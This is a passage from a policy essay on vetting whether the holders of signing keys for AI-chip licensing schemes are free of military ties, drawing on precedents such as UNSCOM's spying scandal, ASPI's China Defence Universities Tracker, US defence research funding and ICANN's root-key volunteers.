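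The camera operation is the more worrying precedent for a key holder because it did not require influence over UNSCOM's leaders, only technicians with a legitimate reason to handle the equipment. A seconded engineer who maintained a key holder's signing equipment might be able to copy the key. Anyone with the copy could then sign authorizations that the holder had refused to sign.

### What Washington admitted

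American officials changed their account within days. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that on 6 January 1999 they acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of the inspections. By 8 January, officials had confirmed the radio monitoring to the Post. The United States had passed on the intelligence relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilize Saddam's government. The officials said this material had been of little use.

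The White House never confirmed the camera operation. Its spokesman would not say whether the United States had hidden it from UNSCOM, and insisted that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used to bring about regime change. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, some newspapers reported that the radio intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. Ritter claimed that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organized it, but he did not offer proof for all his allegations.

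UNSCOM's leaders denied wrongdoing. Butler answered "Absolutely not!" when asked whether his staff were spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Ekeus denied in 1999 that he had known of the camera operation. In 2002 he was more critical of Washington and said the Americans had wanted to know how Iraq's security services were organized and where Saddam was hiding. The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* notes that he did not make clear which incidents happened while he was in charge. Åke Sellström, a former inspector, remembered a colleague who made too many copies of documents and others who visited their embassies at night, according to the NZ Herald.

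Early press reports also disagreed about which agency was responsible. According to an article on the Federation of American Scientists website (1999), the New York Times described one CIA spy setting up a listening device, while Time described several Defense Intelligence Agency operatives. The Defense Intelligence Agency, unlike the CIA, is part of the Pentagon, so under a clause that mentioned only military ties, UNSCOM's status could have depended on which report was right.

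### What it cost the inspectorate

Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December, just before the American and British air strikes. The main press reports of the scandal appeared weeks later, so the scandal did not drive the inspectors out, but the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for its abolition, and Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term.

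In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another inspectorate, UNMOVIC. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's official investigation into the Iraq war, links the decision to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy. UNMOVIC did not start inspections until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left. The spying was only one cause of the gap, since Iraq also rejected the Council's terms.

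The UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284* made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. The UN employed them directly and funded the inspectorate from Iraqi oil revenue, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. National intelligence agencies could give UNMOVIC information but could not expect any in return.

A key holder would benefit from copying the rule on intelligence, because it may need to receive intelligence but rarely needs to send any back. But the rule would be hard to apply without exceptions. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that inspectors routinely asked supplier countries about suspicious equipment they found in Iraq, and it distinguishes this from spying. A key holder that asked a government to trace a smuggled chip would likewise reveal something about what it had found.

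### The UN's scientific panel on AI

UNSCOM's mandate did not stop an intelligence service from using the commission's staff and equipment. The UN's newest AI body, a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, also relies on its mandate to keep it non-military. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the panel, limits its work to "the non‑military domain".

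That limit applies to the panel's subject matter, not to its members. The resolution bars employees of the UN system from serving but does not mention military ties, so a serving colonel could sit on the panel. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must keep their disclosures up to date once appointed. A job with a defence ministry would presumably count as a professional interest, but disclosing it would not automatically disqualify anyone.

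The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre explains that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. They serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the position as unpaid, so most of them presumably depend on another employer. The resolution requires donors' voluntary contributions to be public but does not require the same of members' disclosures. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the panel's rules whether any member receives military money.

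Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. According to a United Nations record of the meeting, Ukraine complained that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* identifies him as Andrei Neznamov. The Assembly appointed him despite the complaint. Ukraine objected to his ties to the state, so a rule against military ties would not have settled the objection.

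Light rules may be adequate for the panel because it only writes reports. A key holder with the same mandate would have a further problem because it could not consider military AI, which the UN discusses separately. The United States did not attend a three-day consultation on that subject in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. If an army were training a dangerous system, this key holder might have to ignore it when deciding whether to sign. Since Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe, a key holder needs members who do not work for a military and a mandate that covers military AI.

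### Three organizations compared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Committee of the Red Cross and NATO give very different results under the four tests.

The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose. Its staff have a guarantee of independence much like Article 100 of the UN Charter. But nuclear inspectors need to know how weapons work, and they often learn this from weapons laboratories. A photograph in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* shows scientists from the military division of France's atomic energy commission taking part in inspections in Iraq in December 2002, three years after the reforms that followed UNSCOM. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority, so 18 governments can direct the agency if all members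 vote.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law. Its governing assembly consists of up to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose their own successors, so no state has a vote. Its staff regularly talk to armies and teach soldiers the law of war, but the committee does not fight or make weapons. Governments provide most of its money, largely through foreign and aid ministries. A limit on income from defence ministries would not count money from those ministries, even though the same governments also control the defence ministries.

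NATO is a military alliance with an American officer as its supreme commander in Europe and a joint military budget funded by its members. Its governing council works by consensus, so any of the 32 members can block a decision, including Iceland, which has no army. If the council had to approve each signature, Iceland alone could cause a pause, even though NATO fails every test.

| Test | IAEA | Red Cross committee | NATO |
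|---|---|---|---|
| Non-military mandate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-military staff | Mostly, but it needs weapons expertise | Mostly, though some Swiss staff may be reservists | No |
| Non-military funding | Mostly, from general government budgets | Mostly, from civilian ministries | No |
| Freedom from instruction by states | No, but no single state can command it | Yes, though it depends on government donors | No |

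A strict reading of the last test would reject the IAEA and almost every other intergovernmental organization, so the clause would admit only private bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under a looser reading, an organization would fail only if a single government could command a signature, and the IAEA would pass.

Some advocates of an AI halt want states to be in charge. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty under an executive council that would begin with the United States and China. Intelligence agencies would help find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to reflect where power lies, and that each country will want to check the other's compliance for itself. Buterin's key holders would need less power, because licensed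 chips would stop without anyone seizing them. But the same governments would first have to let manufacturers install the licensing circuits, and they may not agree if they have no say over the keys.

The looser reading also needs a rule about allies. Governments that have promised to defend one another may vote together in an AI race, and several NATO members usually sit on the IAEA's board. A drafter who counts each as an independent vote will overestimate how hard it is to get a signature.

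## Whether the absence of military ties can be verified

The exclusions proposed so far depend on facts about a body's work, owners, income and staff. No single document can prove that a body has no military ties, and an investigator who finds none may have missed a single contract or letter of appointment that would prove one. The search is also very wide, because nearly every state has armed forces and any of them might want influence over a key.

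Finding no military tie is good evidence that none exists only if a real tie would probably have appeared in the records searched. A charter normally names everyone who can appoint the board, so if it gives no army that power, the investigator can be fairly sure that no army has it by law. Finding nothing in a newspaper archive is much weaker evidence, because few ties make the news.

### What each kind of record can miss

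| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and charters | Who has a legal right to appoint leaders or give orders | Informal orders, secret agreements, emergency powers in other laws |
| Ownership registers | Who holds a company's shares | Nominees who hold shares for somebody else; bodies without shareholders |
| Budgets and accounts | Declared income from defence ministries | Secret funds, money that arrives through intermediaries, unpaid help |
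| Procurement records | Military contracts, often with dates and prices | Classified contracts and subcontracts |
| Staff histories | Past military or intelligence service | False CVs, and recruitment by a service after hiring |
| Security clearances | That a state trusts a body or person with its secrets | Ties that need no clearance, and clearances that a state keeps secret |
| Leaks | Ties that the parties hid | Anything nobody has leaked |

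Charters and registers are the most complete of these records, but they cover only formal powers. Registers can also omit owners. Crypto AG's owners, for example, held bearer shares, which kept them off any register.

What an institution's accounts show depends on how someone has labelled the money. *Defence Research in European Universities*, a position paper from the League of European Research Universities (LERU), argues that research has become harder to class as civil or military. The difficulty is greatest for work that defence planners consider relevant but export-control law does not cover. A university can honestly record such work under physics or materials science, and an auditor reading the accounts would see no military project.

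Procurement notices are more useful for confirming known military ties than for finding hidden ones. In the Chinese notices that McFaul and colleagues collected, the state companies with the most AI-related contracts were CETC, CASC and NORINCO. These companies make military electronics, missiles and armaments, and their ties to the military were already known.

Staff and institutions can also describe themselves misleadingly. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019) records that the Chinese armed forces sent more than 2,500 scientists to foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, some of them under civilian cover. It also describes a Beijing research centre that works in English and professes a commitment to "science without borders". The academy that makes China's nuclear weapons founded the centre, but the centre's English website did not mention the connection. Many defence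 laboratories at Chinese universities have English names that leave out the word "defence", and one type is usually called a "Ministry of Education Laboratory (B-category)" in English. An investigator who read only English would miss these ties, although some are plain in Chinese.

A security clearance is unusually strong evidence of a military tie. Chinese universities and companies need one to take part in classified weapons projects, and a department of the Central Military Commission helps oversee the system. More than 150 universities had a clearance by November 2017, but there are three classes, and Joske could identify only eight universities with the highest. Not having a clearance does little to show that an organization has no military ties, because the armed forces' own units apparently don't need one.

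Public evidence of military ties can disappear after a report cites it. Some of the Chinese government and university web pages cited in the 2019 report later went offline, according to *The 2025 expansion* (2025) by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). ASPI kept the broken links because some were the last public evidence of details such as a university's clearance level. An institution applying for an authorization key would know which records investigators planned to check and could alter or remove them first.

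### The China Defence Universities Tracker

ASPI's tracker, the database introduced in Joske's report, is one of the largest public attempts to measure military affiliation. In 2019 it covered 159 Chinese institutions, graded by risk. Of these, 92 were "very high" risk: 52 military institutions, eight security or intelligence institutions, the 12 leading defence conglomerates and 20 civilian universities. Another 23 civilian universities were "high" risk and 44 were "medium" or "low".

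ASPI grades each institution using a matrix of factors, including its number of defence laboratories and defence research topics, its partnerships with the arms industry, the type of government agency that supervises it, and any known espionage or similar misconduct. Each profile opens by explaining the factors behind the grade. The published method does not give the factors' weights, though ASPI invites readers to ask about the matrix.

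ASPI added 15 civilian universities to the tracker in May 2021 and about 20 institutions in September 2025, bringing the total to more than 180. The 2025 expansion also added the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ASPI describes but does not grade, and corporate and procurement data from the company WireScreen. In September 2026, ASPI added 16 more of the academy's institutes and eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau.

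The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* attributes ASPI's 2025 grade revisions to deeper partnerships between dozens of leading universities and state-owned arms manufacturers. That may well be true, but ASPI had also obtained better data by then. A researcher who looks harder will find more ties even if their real number stays the same, so a higher grade doesn't by itself show that a university has moved closer to the military.

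The expanded tracker is available only to subscribers. University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025) warned readers of the change. ASPI says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it needs the income to sustain the project and wants to protect its work from others who republish it. Only the profiles of Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University remain free.

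A body that chose key holders could easily afford a licence, so the paywall would hardly affect its research. The paywall would be a bigger problem for everyone else. A rejected candidate would have to pay to see the evidence, and the public could not check whether the body had read it correctly. In the WuXi case, the Pentagon's misreading of a percentage came to light because the company could examine the source.

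### Work, contact and control

ASPI's grades measure what it calls "proximity" to China's military and security agencies. They are meant to warn foreign universities that a Chinese partner might pass their research to the military. Contact matters a great deal for that purpose, because one shared laboratory is enough for a leak. The people running a key-holding scheme need to know whether a military could make the institution sign, and most of ASPI's factors are not direct evidence of that.

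The supervising agency comes closest to showing who commands an institution, because a supervisor may be able to appoint leaders or give orders. Defence laboratories show what work an institution does, which is relevant to the function test. Partnerships with arms companies show contact. Other factors are less direct, such as the links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China Seas that partly led ASPI to grade Shanghai University "high". Those links reveal something about the university's politics but not who commands it.

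A low-risk grade does not prove that a university is independent. It has the same duty to assist the intelligence services as every other Chinese organization, and ASPI warns that its entries might not include all of an institution's links.

Even specialists have found it hard to establish who supervises the Seven Sons of National Defence, the Chinese universities they study most. The universities belong to the industry ministry, but some English-language sources list them under its defence agency, SASTIND. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, a Harvard study, found only one Chinese primary source that supported this view, while all the others pointed to the ministry. In March 2024 CSET corrected the same mistake in its own study of Chinese graduates. Such an error could determine whether a key holder is excluded, because SASTIND exists to equip the armed forces and the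 ministry mostly does other things.

Murphy then found that the ministry exercises control by funding the universities, giving them high-level guidance, and taking part in choosing their leaders. University yearbooks and announcements show that it decided the appointment of some vice-presidents and sent representatives to the meetings that announced several presidents and Party secretaries. This is much better evidence of control than a count of laboratories, and Murphy obtained it by reading public sources closely. The ministry is civilian, but the Seven Sons should still fail the exclusion proposed here because they develop weapons.

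Murphy also qualified the tracker's use of joint-construction agreements as an indicator. Joske counted 101 agreements since 1999 in which SASTIND or its predecessor undertook to "jointly construct" 61 universities with other agencies, 38 of them in 2016. SASTIND uses these agreements to support defence laboratories and draw universities into military projects. But joint construction began in Guangdong province in the early 1990s as a way for central and local government to run universities together. In 2011, ministries and local governments were jointly constructing 39 universities, and SASTIND was involved in only four. The health and agriculture ministries signed such agreements too. The terms probably vary, so an investigator would have to read each agreement to learn whether it gave SASTIND a say in appointments or only paid for a laboratory.

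CSET looked instead at the jobs graduates take. It examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities and found that state-owned defence companies had hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of them. About three-quarters of those graduates, roughly 4,500, came from the Seven Sons. Joske's figure for the Seven Sons was more than 10,000 a year. The figures differ partly because Joske's sources counted the whole defence research sector, including the nuclear weapons academy and some private suppliers, while CSET counted only direct hires by the state companies.

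Employment data can reveal a university's role in the arms industry, but hiring a university's students gives a missile company no say in how the university is run. CSET also found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities seem to have some connection to the defence industry, and that 13 American technology companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft, had set up training programmes with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019. If contact were enough to count as affiliation, the exclusion would cover not only the Seven Sons but also most Chinese universities and much of the American technology industry.

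The grades may still be informative. Joske found that institutions with strong military and security links featured disproportionately in cases of espionage and illegal exports. This supports the grades less than it seems to, because ASPI also counts known espionage when it assigns them. The tracker is best used for leads, which an investigator would follow up by finding out who appoints an institution's leaders.

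### Comparable data for Western universities

No Western equivalent of the tracker seems to exist, but some of the underlying data are better for the United States than for China. The US government surveys universities every year about their research spending. *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form*, a table from the government's science statistics centre (NCSES), shows that the Pentagon paid for $10.2 billion of university research in the 2024 financial year. The table below gives each American university's Pentagon funding as a share of its total research spending, which is taken from NCSES's *Total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at higher education institutions*. The Chinese figures are Joske's.

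| University | Share of research spending | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| University of Dayton | 91% | Pentagon money, 2024 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 60% | Pentagon money, 2024 |
| Beihang University | About 60% | Defence research, late 2010s |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 52% | Defence research, 2018 |
| Johns Hopkins University | 44% | Pentagon money, 2024 |
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | About 30% | Defence research, 2015 |
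| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 13% | Pentagon money, 2024 |
| Harvard University | 4% | Pentagon money, 2024 |

By this measure, Georgia Tech depends on military research about as heavily as Beihang, one of the Seven Sons. The comparison is rough because the American figures are classified by funder and the Chinese figures by type of research. The Pentagon also funds a lot of medical research. Life sciences accounted for $48 million of the $51 million it provided to the University of California, San Francisco. Funding is also only one kind of tie, and a ministry helps choose Beihang's leaders, whereas the Pentagon does not appoint Georgia Tech's president. Murphy left a proper comparison of the two countries' defence-funded universities to future research.

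Accounting rules can also hide a tie that nobody is trying to conceal. Johns Hopkins runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, a large military research centre, and Gowder, of the research-policy organization SSTI, says the university's figures include it. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lists Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs, among the centres the Pentagon sponsors. NCSES surveys these federally funded centres separately, so MIT's 13% probably excludes Lincoln Laboratory. Anyone relying on the table alone would conclude that MIT had far weaker military ties than Johns Hopkins.

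British data are patchier, and some come from campaigners. CAAT (2024), a group that opposes the arms trade, lists £13.4 million in research and academic funding from Rolls-Royce since 2016 in its profile of the University of Strathclyde in Scotland. Rolls-Royce makes engines for airliners as well as warplanes, so the total does not show how much of the work was military. ASPI, which has very different politics and was looking for a different kind of tie, records a joint institute with Strathclyde in its entry for Dalian Maritime University, updated in November 2026.

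Universities can also withhold the information. In *Research funded by arms trade companies*, its response to a request under Britain's freedom of information law, the University of East Anglia confirmed that it held data on its research with arms companies but said it could not provide any. Other institutions advertise their ties. Britain's Defence Universities Alliance required applicants to have strong existing links to defence, according to RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, so an investigator could start with its membership list.

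### How many hidden ties would survive vetting

Suppose 20% of the organizations that apply for a key have a hidden military tie. Suppose also that vetting catches 60% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 would have a hidden military tie and 800 would have none. Vetting would catch 120 of the 200 and pass the other 80. It would also wrongly reject 40 of the 800 and pass the other 760. Of the 840 applicants that passed, 80 (about 9.5%) would still have a military tie.

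In general, if *p* is the share of applicants with a hidden tie, *c* the share of those that vetting catches and *f* the share of clean applicants it wrongly rejects, the affiliated share of those that pass is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The next table varies the catch rate and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Hidden ties caught | Affiliated bodies that pass, per 1,000 applicants | Affiliated share of those that pass |
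|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 20.8% |
| 30% | 140 | 15.6% |
| 60% | 80 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 40 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 10 | 1.3% |

Vetting that detected no hidden military ties would slightly raise the affiliated share, because it would still exclude some bodies without such ties. Vetting would have to detect about 96% of hidden ties to reduce the affiliated share to 1%.

There would be far fewer than 1,000 applicants, and perhaps only one non-military seat. In that case, 9.5% is the chance that the body holding the seat is secretly affiliated with the military.

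The starting assumption that 20% of applicants have hidden military ties matters as much as the catch rate. A military that wanted a key would encourage organizations it controlled to apply, while many organizations without military ties would not want the burden. If half of the applicants had hidden ties, about 30% of those who passed the same vetting would have them.

A second investigation helps if it uses different evidence. Two investigators who each caught 60% of hidden ties independently would together catch 84%. If each also wrongly rejected 5% of clean bodies, the affiliated share of the bodies that passed would fall from 9.5% after one investigation to about 4.2% after both. If both investigators read the same charters and accounts, they would miss the same ties, and the second would add almost nothing.

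Nobody could directly measure what share of military ties vetting catches, because the ties it missed would stay hidden. But vetters could test their method on old cases, for example by checking whether it would have exposed Crypto AG's hidden ties from the records available in 1980. It probably would not have, unless the company's employees or its lawyers in Liechtenstein had revealed them.

### Who should judge

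States hold the best evidence of hidden ties, because their intelligence services can intercept messages and recruit informants. But they keep most of it secret, as the Pentagon did with part of its case against DJI. They also have a stake in the decision, since the non-military key holder may one day stop their computers. This problem has not yet arisen in any key-holding scheme, so the comparison of possible judges below rests on reasoning and loose analogies.

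The simplest option is to adopt a national list. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names foreign research institutions that the department considers a threat. From the 2026 financial year, the department may not fund basic research that involves any of them. The list includes obvious military academies, but also Fudan University, Moscow State University and a Russian centre for marine biology. It gives each institution's name and country but no reason for including it. The Chinese name printed for the Air Force Command College means "institution code", which looks like a column heading copied by mistake.

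A small error like that does little harm on a list of about 130 institutions, but it is a bad sign for a key-holding scheme, where misidentifying one body could decide who holds the seat. The larger objection is that every institution on the list is in China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese list would presumably name American and Japanese institutions. If a body appeared on neither list, neither government would have checked it for ties to that government's own forces or those of its allies.

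A think tank's database has some of the same weaknesses. ASPI calls itself independent, and it explains its grades more fully than the Pentagon explains its list. But the US State Department funded the database's launch, and Australia's Defence Department has long provided much of ASPI's money. ASPI's licence terms also describe it as a "Commonwealth company", which means the Australian government controls it. China would not accept ASPI as the judge, however accurate its research.

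An independent panel with the power to demand accounts, trace owners and question staff could do better. Its members might be auditors, lawyers and former inspectors from several countries. It could publish its reasons and let the candidate answer them, as the appeals court required of the Pentagon in the Hesai case.

Secret evidence would be the panel's weak point, because the panel would need intelligence to find the best-hidden ties but would get only what states chose to share. A government could supply only the reports that damaged candidates it disliked, and forbid the panel to show them to anyone. A fair rule would let the panel use secret reports to decide where to look, but reject a candidate only on evidence the candidate has seen. This rule would let some military-affiliated candidates through. Somebody would also have to vet the panel's members, though that is easier than vetting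 a large organization.

Rival states could also vet the candidates and object to those they distrust. Each state would have a strong reason to look for the other's hidden ties, and their intelligence services would draw on different evidence, so one could find ties that the other missed. A state could object without revealing how it learned of a tie. If the United States and China both investigated a candidate and neither objected, that would be better evidence of independence than any public record.

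If states could object to candidates, the lack of an objection would not be conclusive evidence that a candidate has no military ties, because a state that discovered a tie might prefer to exploit it. Switzerland's intelligence service did so when it learned who owned Crypto AG. States can also abuse a right to object. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets countries refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the most experienced ones.

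The abuse could be worse with key holders. Two governments in an AI race might both want the chips to keep running, so they would most fear the candidate most likely to refuse its signature. Unlimited objections would let them remove every independent candidate and leave only the pliable ones.

Limiting the number of objections would reduce this danger. If *s* states may each strike out *q* candidates without giving reasons, at least *sq* + 1 candidates must apply to guarantee that one remains. Three states with two objections each would need seven candidates, and five states would need eleven. Few major international bodies are likely to want a key, so each state could probably have only one such objection. To exclude anyone else, it would have to bring evidence to the panel, as any other objector would.

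A panel that decides on open evidence, with each rival also allowed one objection it need not explain, seems the least bad of these options. The panel could use national lists and ASPI's tracker as leads. It could then state which records it had examined, up to what date, and that it had found no disqualifying tie in them. It should not certify that a body has no military ties, because it could not know that.

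## Writing and enforcing the exclusion

A panel's finding that a key holder had come under an army's control would not by itself stop chips from accepting that holder's signatures. A chip can check that a signature matches a public key but not who controls the key holder, so an army that took over a holder could produce valid signatures the next day. The people who choose the holders and replace the keys therefore have to enforce the exclusion.

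### Who can replace a key

How easily anyone can remove a holder depends on where the chip stores the public keys. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would block part of the chip's work unless it had recently received authorization. The manufacturer would build the public keys into these circuits, so nobody could change the keys later. This protects against tampering, but a disqualified holder's key would stay in every chip for as long as the chip lasted. Petrie does not try to settle who should give the authorization.

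The earlier design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) has the opposite problem. It keeps the regulator's public key in firmware that the chip manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could remove a disqualified holder with an ordinary update. But it could remove an honest holder just as easily, or release firmware that needs no licence. Whoever controlled the manufacturer's signing key would have more power than all three key holders, and a government could try to compel the manufacturer, as the American government tried to compel Apple. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that it may be feasible to transfer the power to approve a chip's software from the manufacturer to a chosen verifier by revoking cryptographic keys.

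A compromise would be to build in the public key of an appointing body, which could sign an order replacing a holder's key with a successor's. The three holders should not have this power. If any two could replace the third, two holders with military ties could remove a non-military holder that refused to sign, and the 3-of-3 rule would protect no better than a 2-of-3 rule. If replacement needed all three votes, a disqualified holder could veto its own removal. The panel that vets candidates could be the appointing body, but it would then need at least as much protection from military control as the holders do.

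### The volunteers who guard the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check that an answer is genuine, and these signatures ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which provides the IANA services. The company Verisign maintains the root zone, the list at the top of the system.

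Outside volunteers have helped safeguard the root key since 2010. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 in active roles and 12 in reserve. Fourteen of the active volunteers are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites, in Virginia and California. Each officer keeps the key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card, and activating the device that holds the root key takes three of a site's seven cards. The other seven active volunteers keep cards with fragments of a key that decrypts the backups. Rebuilding that key takes five fragments.

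IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (3 October 2025) still requires the officers to come from "organizationally separate parties not affiliated with PTI, ICANN, or Verisign". IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from an organization affiliated with those three, while the list of volunteers excludes only people "directly affiliated" with them. Someone who worked for a company that Verisign partly owned might therefore be excluded under the *Criteria* but not under the wording in the list. None of the three documents defines affiliation.

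In 2010 the rule also excluded affiliates of the US Department of Commerce, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection*. The department oversaw the root zone at the time. The US government gave up that role in 2016, and the current rule no longer mentions the department.

The rule is easier to apply than Buterin's clause because it names the organizations that volunteers must be independent of. But it sets no minimum period of independence. Vinton Cerf, one of the first cryptographic officers, chaired ICANN's board until late 2007, less than three years before he took the role.

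IANA fills vacancies from the reserve list, whose members have already passed background checks. It can retire an officer after five years, but it replaces at most one officer for long service at each scheduled ceremony, an event at which staff and volunteers use the key. A departing officer stays until a successor can take over. The seven holders of the recovery fragments have no term limit, and three have served since 2010. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* lists reporting ineligibility as a duty of volunteers in reserve, but not of those in active roles, who are the ones with access.

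ICANN controls the sites and the equipment, so the volunteers cannot use the root key on their own. They also cannot stop ICANN from using it. According to slides from ICANN (2020), two volunteers had resigned and their deposit boxes "were drilled out". According to board minutes from April 2020, the sites "were expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster (ICANN, 2020).

ICANN used this provision during the Covid pandemic, when most volunteers could not travel. Its plan had four options: a normal ceremony, one with only the volunteers who lived in the United States, one with only staff in Los Angeles, and, if nobody could use the key, no signing. Without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail worldwide in July 2020. Four volunteers handed their credentials to staff and took part remotely, and the staff signed enough material for nine months instead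 of the usual three. Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* presents an account of these events by PTI's president, Kim Davies.

This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, but it would defeat the purpose of Buterin's scheme, which depends on the power to withhold a signature. If staff could sign whenever a holder was absent, they could also sign whenever it refused. And if they had already signed nine months of authorizations, a refusal would have no effect for nine months. The root key volunteers are a good model for choosing independent people and replacing them in an orderly way, but not for designing a veto, because they have no power to block a signature.

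### A sample criterion

No published rule defines "non-military-affiliated" for key holders. The untested draft below combines the function and control tests with limits borrowed from other fields. An "excluded body" is anything that the draft's opening clause bars.

> A body may not hold the non-military key if it is an armed force, a defence ministry or an intelligence service. It also may not hold the key if it, or any body under the same control, designs, makes, maintains or operates weapons for an armed force, fights alongside one, or does intelligence work for a government.

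These bodies have their own reasons to keep advanced computers running, even if nobody gives them orders. The clause covers bodies under the same control so that a weapons maker cannot give the key to a civilian subsidiary. The clause would wrongly admit some bodies that work closely with armies but do not handle weapons. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, describes itself as civil-military and helps air forces share airspace with airlines. The clause would let Eurocontrol hold a key, although Eurocontrol might hesitate to refuse a signature that its military partners wanted.

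> A body may not hold the key if an excluded body has the power to give it orders, or to choose or remove enough of its decision-makers to decide a vote on signing, even if the excluded body has never used that power. Serving officers, active reservists and current intelligence employees may not vote on signing or have access to the key.

The words "used or unused" follow a US procurement rule, *904.7101 Definitions*, which counts a foreign government's power over a company's appointments "whether exercised or exercisable". That rule also covers power that comes from "operation of law", but the draft covers only powers over the particular body. Whoever chooses the holders would judge general emergency laws separately.

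The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons would not have been excluded under this clause in early 2002, because no army could dismiss its director-general. But the United States gathered enough votes from other governments to remove him.

> A body remains ineligible for three years after the excluded work or tie ends. Former career officers and intelligence employees may not vote on signing or have access to the key for ten years after they leave.

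These waiting periods, modelled on the stock exchange and Peace Corps rules, stop anyone from qualifying by ending a military tie at the last moment. But the three-year period can outlast the problem it is meant to address. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, moved from the Ministry of Defence to a civilian department in 2011. It would have remained ineligible until 2014, although the ministry could no longer direct it.

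> In each of the past three financial years, the body must have received no more than 5% of its income from excluded bodies of all countries combined. Staff, equipment and services that excluded bodies provide free of charge count as income at their normal cost.

A body that needs military money may sign an authorization to keep that money. The exclusion's second sentence covers arrangements like UNSCOM's, in which governments lent UNSCOM 112 people who would hardly have appeared as income in its accounts. But it could also penalize a relief agency that used an army's aircraft after an earthquake. One expensive airlift might take the agency over the 5% limit and disqualify it for three years, even though it had no lasting dependence on the army. The panel could exempt emergency help, but an army could then describe its other support as emergency help.

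> The body must publish every smaller contract, grant, joint project and loan of staff that involves an excluded body. It must tell the panel about any security advice it receives from an intelligence service.

Disclosure lets outsiders add up ties that are harmless individually, and challenge the panel if it has missed something. It does little against an organization that lies, and it may make a university that discloses forty small contracts look worse than a front company that discloses none.

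> Before it next signs, the body must report any change that could affect its eligibility. It must also report any attempt by a government to influence its signature or gain access to its key.

This clause requires holders to remain eligible, and because they sign weekly, it gives them at most a week to report. The clause fails when the law forbids the report, as China's intelligence law or a secret American court order might. A holder could publish a weekly declaration, known as a warrant canary, that it had received no such order, and stop publishing it if it received one. This safeguard is uncertain because a government that can compel a signature may also try to compel the declaration.

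### Disqualifying a holder under a 3-of-3 rule

Suppose the panel finds that the only non-military holder has been getting a tenth of its income from a defence ministry. If the panel forbids the holder to sign and the chips still require three signatures, every licensed machine stops when the current week's authorization runs out. If the panel changes the requirement to the other two signatures, the machines keep running, but two holders with military ties can authorize them without a third. The panel could also let the disqualified holder keep signing until a replacement takes over. That would keep the machines running and the three-signature requirement in place, but the holder might no longer be willing to refuse to sign.

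Someone who wanted a pause could accuse a holder that was signing normally, hoping that its removal would stop the chips. During a pause, someone who wanted to end it could accuse the holder that was refusing to sign. The chips should then stay off until a new non-military holder has signed, because otherwise a state could end any pause by discrediting one organization.

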